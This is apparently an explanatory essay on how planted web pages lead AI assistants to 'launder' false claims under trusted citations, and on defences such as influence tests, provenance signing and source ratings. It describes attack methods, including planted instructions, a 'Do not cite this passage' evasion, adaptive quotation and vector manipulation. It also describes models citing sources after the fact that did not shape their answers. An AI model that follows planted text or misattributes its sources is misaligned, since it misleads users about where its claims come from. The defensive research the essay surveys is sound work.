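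The owner can also keep trying. Demir and Canbaz's best checker accepted 3.7% of the claims that the source didn't mention. If the assistant laundered twenty versions of such a claim, and each passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one passed would be about 53%. Limiting how many questions one account can ask would slow the owner down on the live service, but it would be less effective against someone who tests attacks elsewhere, as Zenity's researchers did on their separate copy of Copilot.

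## Can a system find out which source really produced the answer?

A support check only compares the claim with the cited page, so it can't show whether that page led the assistant to make the claim. An operator trying to correct a false answer needs to know this, because a laundered citation points to the wrong page to remove.

### Four words that move a citation

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document helped cause the statement. In 2024 they derived a test from this definition. If a model relied on a document, adding irrelevant text elsewhere shouldn't change which document it cites, as long as the answer stays the same.

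The researchers tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. The model answered each question from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the same question again.

| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it for that phrase |
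|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model hadn't cited | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The stray words "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage are not evidence that the emperor penguin is the biggest penguin. Wallat and colleagues therefore interpreted citations of such passages as signs of post-rationalization, in which the model already has its answer and cites whichever passage seems to match.

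They tested one model and had no control condition. Khan and Bhuyan added one in 2026: how often the model would cite the passage without the planted phrase. For a passage the model had ignored, that rate is zero, because removing the phrase restores the original text and the original answer. For a passage already cited elsewhere in the answer, the rate can be 100%, so a high citation rate with the phrase may not show that the phrase had any effect. In one such comparison, the model cited the passages 79% to 90% of the time with the phrase and every time without it.

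Planting four words in ignored passages moved the citation for 14% and 15% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on questions about other web pages. In one case, the model was asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

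These rates are far below 57%. Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model (Qwen2.5-7B) and chose the planted words differently. They also counted every case, while Wallat and colleagues counted only the 63% to 70% in which the old phrase reappeared in the new answer. The difference in counting can't explain the whole gap, since 57% of 63% is still 36%.

Neither experiment directly measures the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the right article the first time, and even a citation that doesn't change could have been added to a fact the model had memorized. The experiments do show that matching words can determine which passage the model cites. This helps the campsite's owner if they want a link to their own page, but it helps less with laundering, where the model has to cite a county notice that the owner can't edit.

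Training a model to answer questions better doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely.

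Rewarding a model for its answers may leave its citations unchanged, because it seems possible to increase citing inside the model without much effect on answering. Van Dort and Heuss identified parts of Llama-3.1-8B that they linked to citing. When they strengthened those parts by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers were almost as accurate as before.

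### Taking away one source at a time

An influence test ignores the citation and looks for the cause. The operator removes one source, runs the model again on the rest, and records how much the probabilities of the words in the answer change. It then puts the source back and removes the next. Guo built a defence against laundering on this idea. The influence of source i is

Δᵢ = KL( p(· | Q, S) ‖ p(· | Q, S without Sᵢ) )

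Here Q is the question, S is the full set of sources, and p stands for the model's probabilities for each word of the answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Guo adds up the divergence over the answer, excluding the citation markers so that the result reflects the content.

The *causal citation gap* compares the most influential source with the one that the assistant cited, written b:

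gap = (largest Δᵢ among all the sources) − Δ_b

The gap is zero if the cited source had the most influence. If another source had more, the gap is positive, and the citation may point to the wrong page.

Guo's clearest figures come from a second version of the measure, aimed at the false answer y*:

Δᵢ(y*) = log P(y* | Q, S) − log P(y* | Q, S without Sᵢ)

This is how far the false answer's log-probability drops when source i is removed. (Guo's printed formula has the opposite sign, but the description and results match this one.) In 20 cases where instructions in the attacker's text had produced the false answer, removing that text lowered the log-probability by 4.55 on average, making the false answer about 95 times less likely. Removing the trusted source that the attacker wanted credited lowered the log-probability by only 0.13, or about 12% in probability. For an answer that cited the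 trusted source, the gap would be 4.55 − 0.13 = 4.42. In the Orrin Lake case, removing the campsite's page would make "open for swimming" far less likely, while removing the county's notice would hardly change its probability.

The deployed defence can't use y*, because that requires knowing which answers are false. It uses the first version, which covers everything in the answer, including parts that the trusted source may have shaped, so the separation is much less clean. The defence could perhaps do better by measuring influence on the claim beside each citation, which requires only the assistant's answer. Guo suggests something similar as future work.

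### What the defence catches

Guo's defence raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold, set so that at most 5% of answers produced without an attack would trigger one. The threshold was zero for the small reference model. After an alarm, the software deletes the most influential source and has the model answer again.

| Attacker's text | Laundered answers caught | False alarms | Laundering before and after |
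|---|---|---|---|
| One false sentence | 2 of 6 | 11% | 6% → 4% |
| Instructions to the model | 10 of 13 | 6% | 13% → 3% |
| Full attack, no instructions | 6 of 13 | 15% | 13% → 7% |

The catch rates are 77% for instructions and 46% for the natural-looking text of the full attack. With 13 cases each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 50% to 92% and 23% to 71%, so even the difference between the rates is uncertain. A sensible explanation for the difference is that, under the full attack, the trusted source had the most influence in 7 of the 13 laundered answers, which left no gap to detect.

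The measured false-alarm rate may overstate the problem. Guo measured it during attacks, when some of the flagged answers may have been false but credited to a source other than the attacker's target, and an operator would want those flagged. For ordinary traffic, the 5% false-alarm rate used to set the threshold is a better guide. If the full attack laundered 100 of 10,000 answers, the defence would catch about 46 of them and raise up to 495 false alarms. Guo's strict support checker would catch 85 but raise 5,841 false alarms.

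Other support checkers have done better than either on easier material, so these results don't show that the influence test is the best way to stop laundering. Its advantage is identifying a page to remove. In about 40% of flagged cases, the model gave the correct answer once the most influential source was removed, and accuracy on questions without an attack stayed at 46%.

Checking every source takes one extra run of the model per source, so an answer with twenty sources needs twenty-one runs, counting the original. The extra runs can happen at the same time, so they mainly add computation and not necessarily delay. Guo also tried a shortcut that checks only the two sources sharing the most words with the answer, plus the cited one if it isn't among them. The shortcut caught 6 of the 13 answers laundered by instructions, while the full check caught 10.

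### Models that cite a lot

The defence failed on some of the models that cite most readily. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, which was 101.8 for Qwen3-4B and 14.7 for Phi-4-mini, it caught nothing on either model. Setting the threshold to zero instead produced false alarms on 28% to 45% of answers.

Guo concludes that these models' ordinary citations already have little connection to what drove their answers, and that the defence therefore "helps most where it is needed least". That may be right, but the way the gap is calculated could also explain the result. Influence is summed over the whole answer, so a longer answer can have a larger gap. If an answer takes one fact from the county's notice and another from the hiking club's guide, only one source can have the most influence overall, and the other will show a gap even if each fact is cited to its real source. An assistant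 like GPT-5.4, with dozens of markers in a typical answer, would constantly trigger alarms unless the test treated each claim separately.

### An attacker who knows about the test

The defence looks for a cited source with too little influence on the answer, so an attacker can try to increase that source's influence. Guo's adaptive attacker adds a short quotation from the trusted source to the planted text. The campsite's owner would only have to copy the opening line of the county's notice onto their page and attribute it to the county.

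| | Full attack | Full attack with the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 68% | 59% |
| Answers that cite the trusted source | 25% | 40% |
| Laundering | 13% | 21% |
| Share of laundered answers caught | 46% | 43% |
| Laundering that remains after the defence | 7% | 12% |

The quotation helped the attacker by producing more laundered answers, while the defence caught about the same share of them. With the defence running, the adapted attack laundered 12% of answers, about as many as the original attack did without the defence. The differences are only a few answers in a hundred, so the exact gain is uncertain. But this was a first attempt using one copied sentence, and a real attacker could try many.

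### When two pages tell the same lie

A more basic weakness of removing sources one at a time is that it can fail to identify any source as the cause when two sources make the same claim. Suppose the campsite's owner gets a friend to publish the same false announcement, and the assistant retrieves both pages. The probability of "open" is 95% with both pages present. It is still 93% with either one removed, because the other remains, but only 2% with both removed. Measured by single removals, each page's influence on the false answer is log(0.95/0.93), or about 0.02, while the influence of the two together is about 3.9.

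Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, planted five false texts per question, each able to produce the wrong answer alone. They then tested how well several methods could pick out the five responsible texts from the 50 retrieved. On one set of questions, only 24% of the texts picked by removing one text at a time were planted ones, compared with 89% for the researchers' own method, TracLLM.

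TracLLM divides the texts into a few groups and scores how much each group contributes to the answer. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats until each group is a single text. One of its scores is based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. To compute this score, TracLLM adds the groups in many random orders and records how much the answer's probability rises each time a group is added. If two groups contain the same information, the one added first gets the credit, even though removing it from the full set would change nothing.

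TracLLM took about 144 seconds per answer in that test and up to 11 minutes with long documents. A simpler method, which gives the model each text alone and checks whether it produces the answer, reached 87% in under two seconds. But it does badly when the answer needs two planted texts together, finding 36% of them in one such test, compared with 91% for TracLLM. An operator could reasonably try the simpler method first.

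The approach that needs the least computation is to ask the model which texts led to its answer. On the same questions, 88% of GPT-4o's choices were correct for planted false statements. When the attacker added "Do not cite this passage" to each planted text, the figure fell to 50%.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids a separate run for every source. It removes about half of the sentences at random, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits an equation in which each sentence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and uses those amounts as influence scores. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. The method can also compute scores for a single statement within a longer answer. If no sentence matters, the model probably relied on its training.

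In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite ranked an injected instruction as the single most influential source over 95% of the time. This figure is not a detection rate, because every answer has a most influential source and someone still has to decide whether it is an attack. The researchers propose having a person inspect the top sources.

### A gap of zero can mean several things

The gap is close to zero when no single removal matters, as with the two campsite pages, even though Guo treats a gap of zero as the sign of an honest citation. It is also close to zero when the model answers from memory and attaches a source that agrees, which is the case that worried Wallat and colleagues. If the model would write "until 1 September" whatever documents it had, removing the county's notice or any other document changes nothing. The largest influence and the cited source's influence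 are then both about zero, so the gap between them is too.

Reporting the cited source's own influence next to the gap would help. If every source has low influence, the model probably answered from memory or found the same evidence in several sources. Wang and colleagues suggest telling these apart by removing all the documents and checking whether the answer is still likely.

The most serious limit is that the gap doesn't reveal a planted source when the assistant cites it honestly. If the campsite's page makes the assistant write "Orrin Lake is open for swimming" and the assistant links to that page, the most influential source is also the cited source. The gap is zero and the citation is faithful, but the claim is false. Moving every doubtful link to the most influential source would turn a laundered claim into one that honestly cites its planted source, just as repairing citations after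 a support check can.

### Tracing the page after a complaint

Finding the real source is much easier for the operator once somebody reports that an answer is false. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a system designed for this situation. It starts from the question and the wrong answer and doesn't use the citation, so laundering doesn't help the attacker hide.

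RAGOrigin ranks the texts in the collection by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in small batches to see which batches reproduce the wrong answer. It stops when at least half of the batches fail to reproduce it. It then scores each text in the batches it tested on similarity to the question, how well the text predicts the question's wording, and how well it predicts the wrong answer. Finally, it splits the texts into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

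In tests on five large collections with nine kinds of attack, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts it examined and missed almost none of the planted ones. Deleting the texts it flagged cut the attacks' success rate from 69–100% to at most 1%. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in commercial model fees.

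These results assume that the report is honest and that an attack caused the error. The final step always produces a high-scoring group, whether or not anyone planted anything. If the county had left an old page online saying the lake was open, RAGOrigin could easily single it out, because the page closely matches the question and makes the wrong answer likely. Finding the page would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the county had attacked the system.

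*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes another method, MIRAGE, which measures how the documents shift the model's predictions, then uses gradients (calculations of how sensitive the output is to each input word) to trace the shift to particular words in the documents. This requires the model's weights, which users of a commercial model don't have. According to Guo, MIRAGE's own evaluation also shows that repeating surface wording can cause wrong attributions, and an attacker can easily repeat words.

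| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer | When it is practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's influence test | The answer's probabilities | One extra run per source | Before display |
| ContextCite | The answer's probabilities | 32 or more extra runs | Before display if the cost is acceptable, or afterwards |
| MIRAGE | The model's weights | Extra runs and gradient calculations | Before display or afterwards |
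| TracLLM | Probabilities, or only the model's text with a cruder score | About 1.5 to 11 minutes | After an incident |
| RAGOrigin | The document collection and a separate open model | About 2 seconds | After someone reports a wrong answer |

RAGOrigin takes two seconds, but it only works once an answer has been identified as wrong, so it can't screen answers before they are displayed. The operator must also have the whole collection of documents. A company can search its own files this way and delete what it finds. An assistant that searches the open web can only examine the pages it retrieved and block the bad ones from future answers.

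The need for a complaint is hardest to avoid with the campsite's planted page. Readers who follow its link find nothing to report, so the first useful report may have to come from a swimmer who arrives at the lake and sees the closure sign.

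## Would signed sources or source ratings make citations safe?

The swimmer learns that the campsite's page was wrong only on reaching the closure sign. An assistant might have avoided the page by considering who published it as well as what it contained. A digital signature can verify who published a page, and a rating adds someone's opinion of whether that publisher is trustworthy.

### What a digital signature proves

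Suppose the county health department signs its closure notice. Its software first computes a fingerprint of the notice, or *hash*, a fixed-length number that depends on every character in the text. Changing "September" to "July" produces a different number, and nobody has a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint. The software then combines the fingerprint with a secret number, the county's *private key*, to make the signature. The county publishes a matching *public key*, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them.

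signature = Sign(private key, hash(notice))

valid or invalid = Verify(public key, hash(notice), signature)

An assistant's software would download the notice, compute the hash itself and run the second step. A valid result means that someone with the county's private key signed exactly this text.

The software also has to know that the key belongs to the county. It usually relies on a *certificate*, in which an authority it already trusts confirms whose key it is. Attaching such a signature to a document is called *provenance signing*.

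Web browsers already use certificates to secure their connections, so an assistant that fetches the notice directly from the county's site has good evidence of where it came from. But the certificate covers only that connection. A signature on the notice itself stays with it when a search engine stores a copy or an employee saves it to a company's files. The signature can also expose a change by someone who has broken into the county's website, as long as the county keeps its private key somewhere else.

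### Where the signature stops

Suppose an assistant retrieves the signed notice and the signature is valid. The assistant's software then strips out the menus and page code and splits the remaining text into passages. A passage has a different fingerprint from the whole page, so the county's signature can't verify a passage by itself. The software can check the page before splitting it and record which page each passage came from, but anyone relying on a passage is then trusting the operator's records rather than the county's signature.

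Signing smaller pieces would help. The Innovator's *Cryptography Could Be The Key To Helping Media Thrive* describes a startup, Encypher, that embeds invisible provenance data in every sentence of an article, mainly to help publishers license their work and prove copying. Software could then verify a single sentence after the split, but it could not check whether the next sentence changes its meaning. If the county's notice began by recalling that the lake opened on 1 June, that sentence would pass verification even without the rest of the notice.

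The signature does not cover the answer that the model writes. The county never signed the sentence "Orrin Lake is open for swimming", and the model generated the citation marker beside it. Only an exact quotation, copied by software, could still match something the county signed. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that uncited passages can shape the answer even when every retrieved document is authentic and every citation refers to a passage the system retrieved.

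### C2PA and signed text

The main standard for provenance signing comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its signed metadata is called Content Credentials. A C2PA *manifest* is a signed bundle of statements, called *assertions*, about how a file was made and edited, along with a hash that ties the manifest to the content. Software checks the signer's certificate against a *trust list*. The current list belongs to a programme that vets products, and an unofficial list came before it (C2PA, 2025).

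Under the current rules, the main signature identifies the tool that produced the manifest. Publishers add their names in a second signed statement, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for checking those statements. The list confirms publishers' identities but, according to IPTC's *Media Provenance*, not the truth of what they publish. A county health department isn't a news publisher, so an assistant would need another reliable source for the department's key.

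C2PA's early adopters mostly signed images, but the standard now covers text too. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three ways to embed a manifest in version 2.4. A web page can carry it in its code, structured text in a comment, and plain text in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting.

The plain-text method represents each of the 256 possible values of a byte with a different variation selector, an invisible character that normally chooses between forms of a visible one. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard that this breaks the standard's rules, although they thought it unlikely to disrupt searching. The signature may also be lost before it reaches an assistant, because attackers can hide instructions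 in invisible characters and a cautious developer may strip such characters from retrieved text.

C2PA announced in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. IPTC's July list of public implementations mostly covers images and video, and includes no assistant that checks signatures on the text it retrieves. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, several camera makers sell models that sign photographs, and LinkedIn shows a small "cr" pin on signed images. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are on the list because they attach credentials to content their own AI systems generate.

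### Approving documents for a company's own collection

A company can set up its own signing without waiting for publishers. It can fingerprint each document when someone approves it, sign the list of fingerprints, and have its assistant ignore any document that is missing from the list or has changed. In Zenity's demonstration, the false bank details reached Copilot because it indexed every incoming email. A rule that payment details may come only from approved files would have kept them out.

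*SMSR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to record a document's origin when it enters the collection. It argues that if a filter checks only the text and the question, an attacker with unlimited attempts can always write something that passes. The proof constructs a text that meets any similarity threshold, so it is less convincing for a filter that could detect false claims. But no such filter is available for the campsite's page, because its false sentence looks like any other announcement.

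The closest practical test is a master's thesis on UK building regulations, He's (2026) *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The attack planted documents with wrong values, such as the width of an escape stair. One defence kept a list of official documents and their hashes, and gave each passage a trust score:

trust = (1 if the document is on the list) + (1 if its hash matches) − (1 if it can't be traced to the list)

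Approved passages scored 2 and planted ones −1, so the planted ones ranked too low to reach the model. The defence also used relevance and signs of unusual text, but most of its effect came from the list. The results cover 72 targeted questions and 78 others, each asked three times.

| | No defence | Approved list |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's value replaced the correct one | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Targeted questions answered correctly | 42% | 86% |
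| Other questions answered correctly | 90% | 92% |

This is a large improvement, but the 2.3% points to a gap in the design. The system also used the whole collection to build a *knowledge graph*, a set of short descriptions of things and their relationships. Those descriptions didn't record which document they came from, so the filter couldn't remove them. The thesis traced the false claim to these descriptions in two cases where the attack still worked. It recommends checking documents before the system indexes them, which should close the gap.

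Closing the leak would probably make the system miss genuine new rules until somebody approved them. The leak hid this problem in the experiment. The thesis added a genuine 2026 amendment to the collection but left it off the list, so the filter excluded its passages as it would a forgery's. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list and 3 when it wasn't in the collection. The graph had leaked the amendment's contents, just as it leaked the attacker's.

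The thesis also tested its defences against attackers who knew about them, including one who rewrote the planted text to look more relevant and less unusual. With all the defences on, none of the planted passages reached the model directly. But these attackers changed their text and didn't try to get a document onto the approved list.

Few researchers have studied this kind of protection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks and only four mainly about protecting a collection or tracing errors back to it. One of the four, *Proof-Carrying Answers*, proposes a cryptographic record of the path from evidence to answer. Nobody appears to have published a test in which an assistant checks publishers' signatures on the open web while an attacker tries to evade the check.

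### A valid signature on the wrong information

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested signed document packs on an assistant running offline on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Checking the signature and hashes exposed an altered passage but let through six of nine invalid updates, including an old pack, an expired one and one signed with a key that the publisher had withdrawn. Adding version numbers, expiry dates and a list of withdrawn keys stopped all nine, and the whole check took under five milliseconds.

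Suppose the county signed a notice in June announcing that the lake was open. The signature would still be valid in August, so the campsite's owner could repost the old notice without forging anything. An expiry date would prevent this, as would software that looks for a newer notice from the same signer.

The researchers then signed a pack of 150 planted passages, aimed at 30 questions that the assistant had previously answered correctly. The pack passed every check, and correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The assistant repeated the planted falsehood on 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other response to one. When support checks were added, 13 of the 14 false answers still got through. These rates may be unusually high, because the attacker had five passages for each question and the model was small, but no signature check could have caught the pack, since its signature was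 genuine.

A signer can also manipulate the search without writing anything false. Packs often include ready-made *vectors*, the lists of numbers that search software compares, because a small device is slow to compute them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) point out in *Signed but Steerable* that a signature on the pack doesn't show that the vectors match the text. Someone who controls the publisher's signing process could attach a misleading vector to a harmless-looking passage and make that passage rank first for a chosen question.

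A device can recompute the vectors and accept small differences, which occur naturally between computers. The attacker can exploit that tolerance. Let θ_g be the angle between the question's vector and the right passage's, and θ_c the angle between the question's vector and the closest competing passage's. The competitor can be moved into first place when

θ_c − θ_g < α

where α is the largest difference in angle that the check accepts. In a test of 3,648 questions, half had a gap of 5.2° or less, so a tolerance of only 2.6° exposed about 25% of them. On the Raspberry Pi, the researchers used a much looser tolerance of 25°, based on the errors of a faster but less precise calculation. They added a note claiming that the requested information wasn't available, with vectors that passed the check, and correct answers fell from 75% to 39%.

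Their solution for databases that store rounded vectors is for the device to compute and round the vectors itself, compare them with the publisher's, and use only its own. This caught all 60 manipulated vectors in one test. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) instead proposes signing the vectors, which would reveal later tampering but wouldn't help if the signer is the attacker.

### Recording the page as it stood

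An assistant's operator can also fingerprint each page the assistant cites, without the publisher's help, by storing the page's hash with its web address, the time and a copy of the text. If the campsite's owner restored the page after the first complaint, the operator could tell from the hash that it had changed and from the copy what it used to contain.

An operator could invent such a record afterwards, so an outsider might want independent proof of its date. C2PA's implementation guidance describes timestamps that serve as "proof of existence" at a trusted time and allows manifests to be stored separately from the file.

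Web pages also change for innocent reasons, such as a new advertisement or comment. Fingerprinting only the cited passage would avoid many of these false alarms, but it would miss a correction added just below the passage.

| | Approving documents on entry | Fingerprinting a page when cited |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The collection's owner | The assistant's operator |
| Practical on the open web? | Only for a limited set of sites | Yes |
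| Stops a planted page? | Yes, unless someone approves it | No |
| Main benefit | Keeps unapproved text from the model | Preserves evidence for later |

### Signing against four attacks

Suppose assistants did check publishers' signatures on the open web. They would handle these four attacks differently.

| Attack | Is the signature valid? | Does signing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the county's notice | No | Yes, if the assistant also rejects unsigned copies |
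| An impostor imitates the county's site | Yes, for the impostor | Only if readers or software know the county's key |
| A stranger posts a falsehood on a reputable site | Yes, for the site | No |
| The assistant credits the campsite's claim to the county | Yes, for the county | No |

The condition in the first row matters because someone who alters the notice can also delete the signature. Ordinary software removes signatures too, so a missing one doesn't prove tampering. IPTC notes, for example, that LinkedIn strips the credentials from images it marks with the "cr" pin. Encypher's chief executive therefore went too far in telling The Innovator that if a reader expects a signature from a trusted source and doesn't find one, somebody must have tampered with the text. An assistant could reject unsigned pages from publishers known to sign everything, but rejecting all unsigned pages today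 would leave it with very few sources.

Impostors are a serious problem for official documents. In the building regulations thesis, fabricated notices of a 2026 amendment led the undefended assistant to present the false value as current in all 18 answers. A check against the government's key would have stopped this, because the impostor couldn't have signed as the government. But if the software accepts any valid certificate, the impostor can sign under a similar-sounding name, and a reader who doesn't know the county's exact name may not notice.

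When a reputable site signs a page, the signature also covers any false comments on it. Signing each comment separately would identify the account that posted it, but wouldn't show whether the comment was honest.

Signing could make laundering worse. A label confirming that the county's notice is authentic would be correct, but readers might think it also applied to the assistant's false sentence about the lake. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed 6,114 people news article previews that included images, with or without provenance labels. The labels made the images seem more credible and raised trust in the news source. The experiment didn't involve AI answers, so it is only indirect evidence of how readers would interpret a label beside a laundered claim.

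In the simpler case of the campsite's original page, the owner could sign it, and the assistant would correctly confirm that it came from the campsite. Someone would still have to decide whether to trust what the campsite says about its own beach.

### Allowing only approved publishers

An *allow-list* restricts an assistant to sources approved in advance. NewsGuard's own chatbot uses one. According to NewsGuard, its journalists have rated more than 36,000 news sources on nine criteria, and the chatbot answers only from about 12,000 sites they consider generally reliable.

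An allow-list is much harder for attackers to get around than signing alone. Anyone can register a website and get a certificate for it, but getting onto the list takes a reputation, or access to a site that already has one. An allow-list also works when the cited page does support the answer and did influence it, a case that support checks and influence tests miss. For example, an assistant that never reads the campsite's page won't repeat its announcement.

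No list of approved sources can keep out every hoax, because a reliable newspaper can be fooled by one or quote one. NewsGuard nevertheless claims that no hoaxes from Russian or Chinese disinformation networks will "infect" its chatbot's answers. A list that approves whole websites also lets in whatever strangers post on them. An operator could approve every government site to include the county's notice, but the scammers behind Dark Sourcery posted many of their fake phone numbers there.

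A list of news sites is also of little help with a question about a lake, because the county health department, the hiking club and the campsite may all be missing from it. An assistant that excludes unrated sites would then miss the closure notice, but one that includes them could find the campsite's page. NewsGuard says that its ratings cover sources responsible for more than 95% of engagement with online news. But planted pages do best on obscure subjects that few others have written about, so much of the risk may lie in the sources that NewsGuard doesn't rate.

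### Ratings beside the citation

A rating can instead appear next to the link, so that readers decide for themselves whether to trust the source. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show trust scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In one example, ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS when answering a question about Ukrainian border crossings. The extension displayed a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution".

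Readers can take in a score in a second, whereas few open a source, and those who do may not discover who owns it. A score could also tell them which sites are partisan, something the chatbots in NewsGuard's election audit almost never did. But people who pay for an extension that shows these scores are probably already more careful than average. NewsGuard also doesn't report in its announcement whether the scores help users reject false answers.

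The score applies to the publisher, not to each claim. TASS can give the right opening hours for a border crossing, and a newspaper with a perfect score can make mistakes. With laundering, the score would help the attacker. If an assistant credited an invented quotation to a newspaper that never printed it, the newspaper's score of 100 would make the quotation more credible.

People also disagree about who should give the scores. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and explains its ratings, so publishers can challenge them. In 2019 it reversed its decision to list MailOnline as unreliable, after admitting it had been wrong on some points. In 2024 it lowered *The New York Times* from 100 to 87.5 for not separating opinion from fact clearly enough. Reasonable editors could disagree about that judgement, and it would matter more if a popular assistant used the score to choose its sources. Letting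 users choose between several raters would divide the power among them, but some users would pick whichever rater agreed with them.

NewsGuard also profits from the concern that its audits raise. The announcement of the extension cites NewsGuard's own tests, in which leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when asked about controversial news topics. The ratings may still be good, but a test by someone who doesn't sell them would be the best evidence that they are useful.

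### Giving some sources more weight

An assistant could read every source but give less weight to the doubtful ones. *CrAM* (2024) does this by adjusting a language model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. CrAM finds the parts of this mechanism that matter most and reduces the attention they give to documents with low credibility scores.

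In a simplified version, suppose the campsite's page would get 60% of the model's attention and the county's notice 40%, and their credibility scores are 0.2 and 1. Multiplying each share by its score gives 0.12 and 0.40. After rescaling to total 100%, the campsite's page gets 23% of the attention and the county's notice 77%. The real method improved the share of exactly correct answers by over 20% on two datasets compared with ordinary retrieval.

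Weighting is less drastic than an allow-list because an unrated site can still contribute when nothing better is available. But it requires access to the model's internals, which the operator of a commercial model has but most developers who use the model don't.

An attacker can influence some ways of scoring sources. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes planted documents that explain why an old answer has supposedly changed and cite invented authorities as independent confirmation. Software that judges credibility from the text could give such a document a high score. Scores based on where a document came from are harder to fake, but they can still be wrong. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tests ranking by provenance on an assistant's stored memories, with every planted memory labelled as untrusted, but a false comment on a trusted website would probably be labelled as trusted.

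Signatures and ratings could therefore complement each other. A signature would let the software give a publisher's score only to pages the publisher really issued, so an impostor couldn't get the county's score. For the question about Orrin Lake, the county's notice would then outweigh the campsite's announcement even if both were signed. But if the county misread a water test and signed a notice that the lake was safe, the assistant would give that notice the same high weight.
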